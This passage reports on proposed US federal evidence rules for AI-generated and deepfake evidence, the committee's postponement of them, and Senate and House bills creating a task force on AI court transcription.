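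The federal courts' evidence committee published a first version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would have applied the standard for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert witness. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reports that lawyers at a hearing in January were sceptical.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the written comments as mixed. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence should always require an expert.

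Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee, attached a revised draft. It covers only "artificial intelligence". The party offering the evidence would have to show that it will help the jury or judge decide the facts, is based on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. That would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation studies, could be enough. The other side would get advance notice.

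Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether it was tested in conditions similar to the case. These would be good questions for a court to ask about its own research tools, but no independent test of the current versions of Westlaw's and Lexis's AI seems to exist. The draft would require a party to prove more about a program before showing its output to a jury than a judge has to know about a program before using it for legal research.

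The committee has drafted Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. A party who calls a recording fake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the recording must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. The first step would prevent lawyers from challenging videos without any basis, but it would also be the harder step for a self-represented litigant who can't afford a forensic expert.

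The committee decided that the rule was not needed for now, partly because only 15 judges in a Federal Judicial Center survey had dealt with deepfake issues. That is 1.6% of the 931 respondents reported in Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. The figure can't include deepfakes that nobody noticed. Even so, a majority of the judges favoured a rule, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

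The 931 replies are more than eight times as many as Northwestern received. They equal about 60% of the 1,561 active bankruptcy, magistrate and district judges on Northwestern's list, though senior judges may have answered too. The Center could evidently collect much better data on judges' own use of AI if the courts asked it to.

On 7 May 2026, the committee postponed action on both drafts. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) calls the delay dramatic. The committee planned to consult lawyers and technology experts at a symposium in October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, lists whether the rules are necessary among the questions for the symposium.

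By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The obstacles included the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin's abstract treats the federal proposal as one that did not survive public comment. That is true of the original text, but the committee had not formally abandoned the revised draft in May. That draft would need another round of public comment before adoption.

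### Bills about transcription

Senator Roger Wicker's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a task force on speech-to-text software, a narrower scope than its title suggests. A House bill of the same name (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 17 March, has the same purpose.

Under the Senate text, the task force would have 15 members, four of them federal employees and 11 outsiders with no ties to AI vendors. The task force would study whether the software makes court records less accurate, whether it changes the words of people with accents or speech impediments, and whether AI-made transcripts should carry a label.

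The Attorney General would have up to 60 days to set up the group, which would then have 18 months to report. The study would cover the use of AI to transcribe hearings, which one survey respondent's chambers does, but not judges using chatbots to draft orders or clerks using CoCounsel for legal research.
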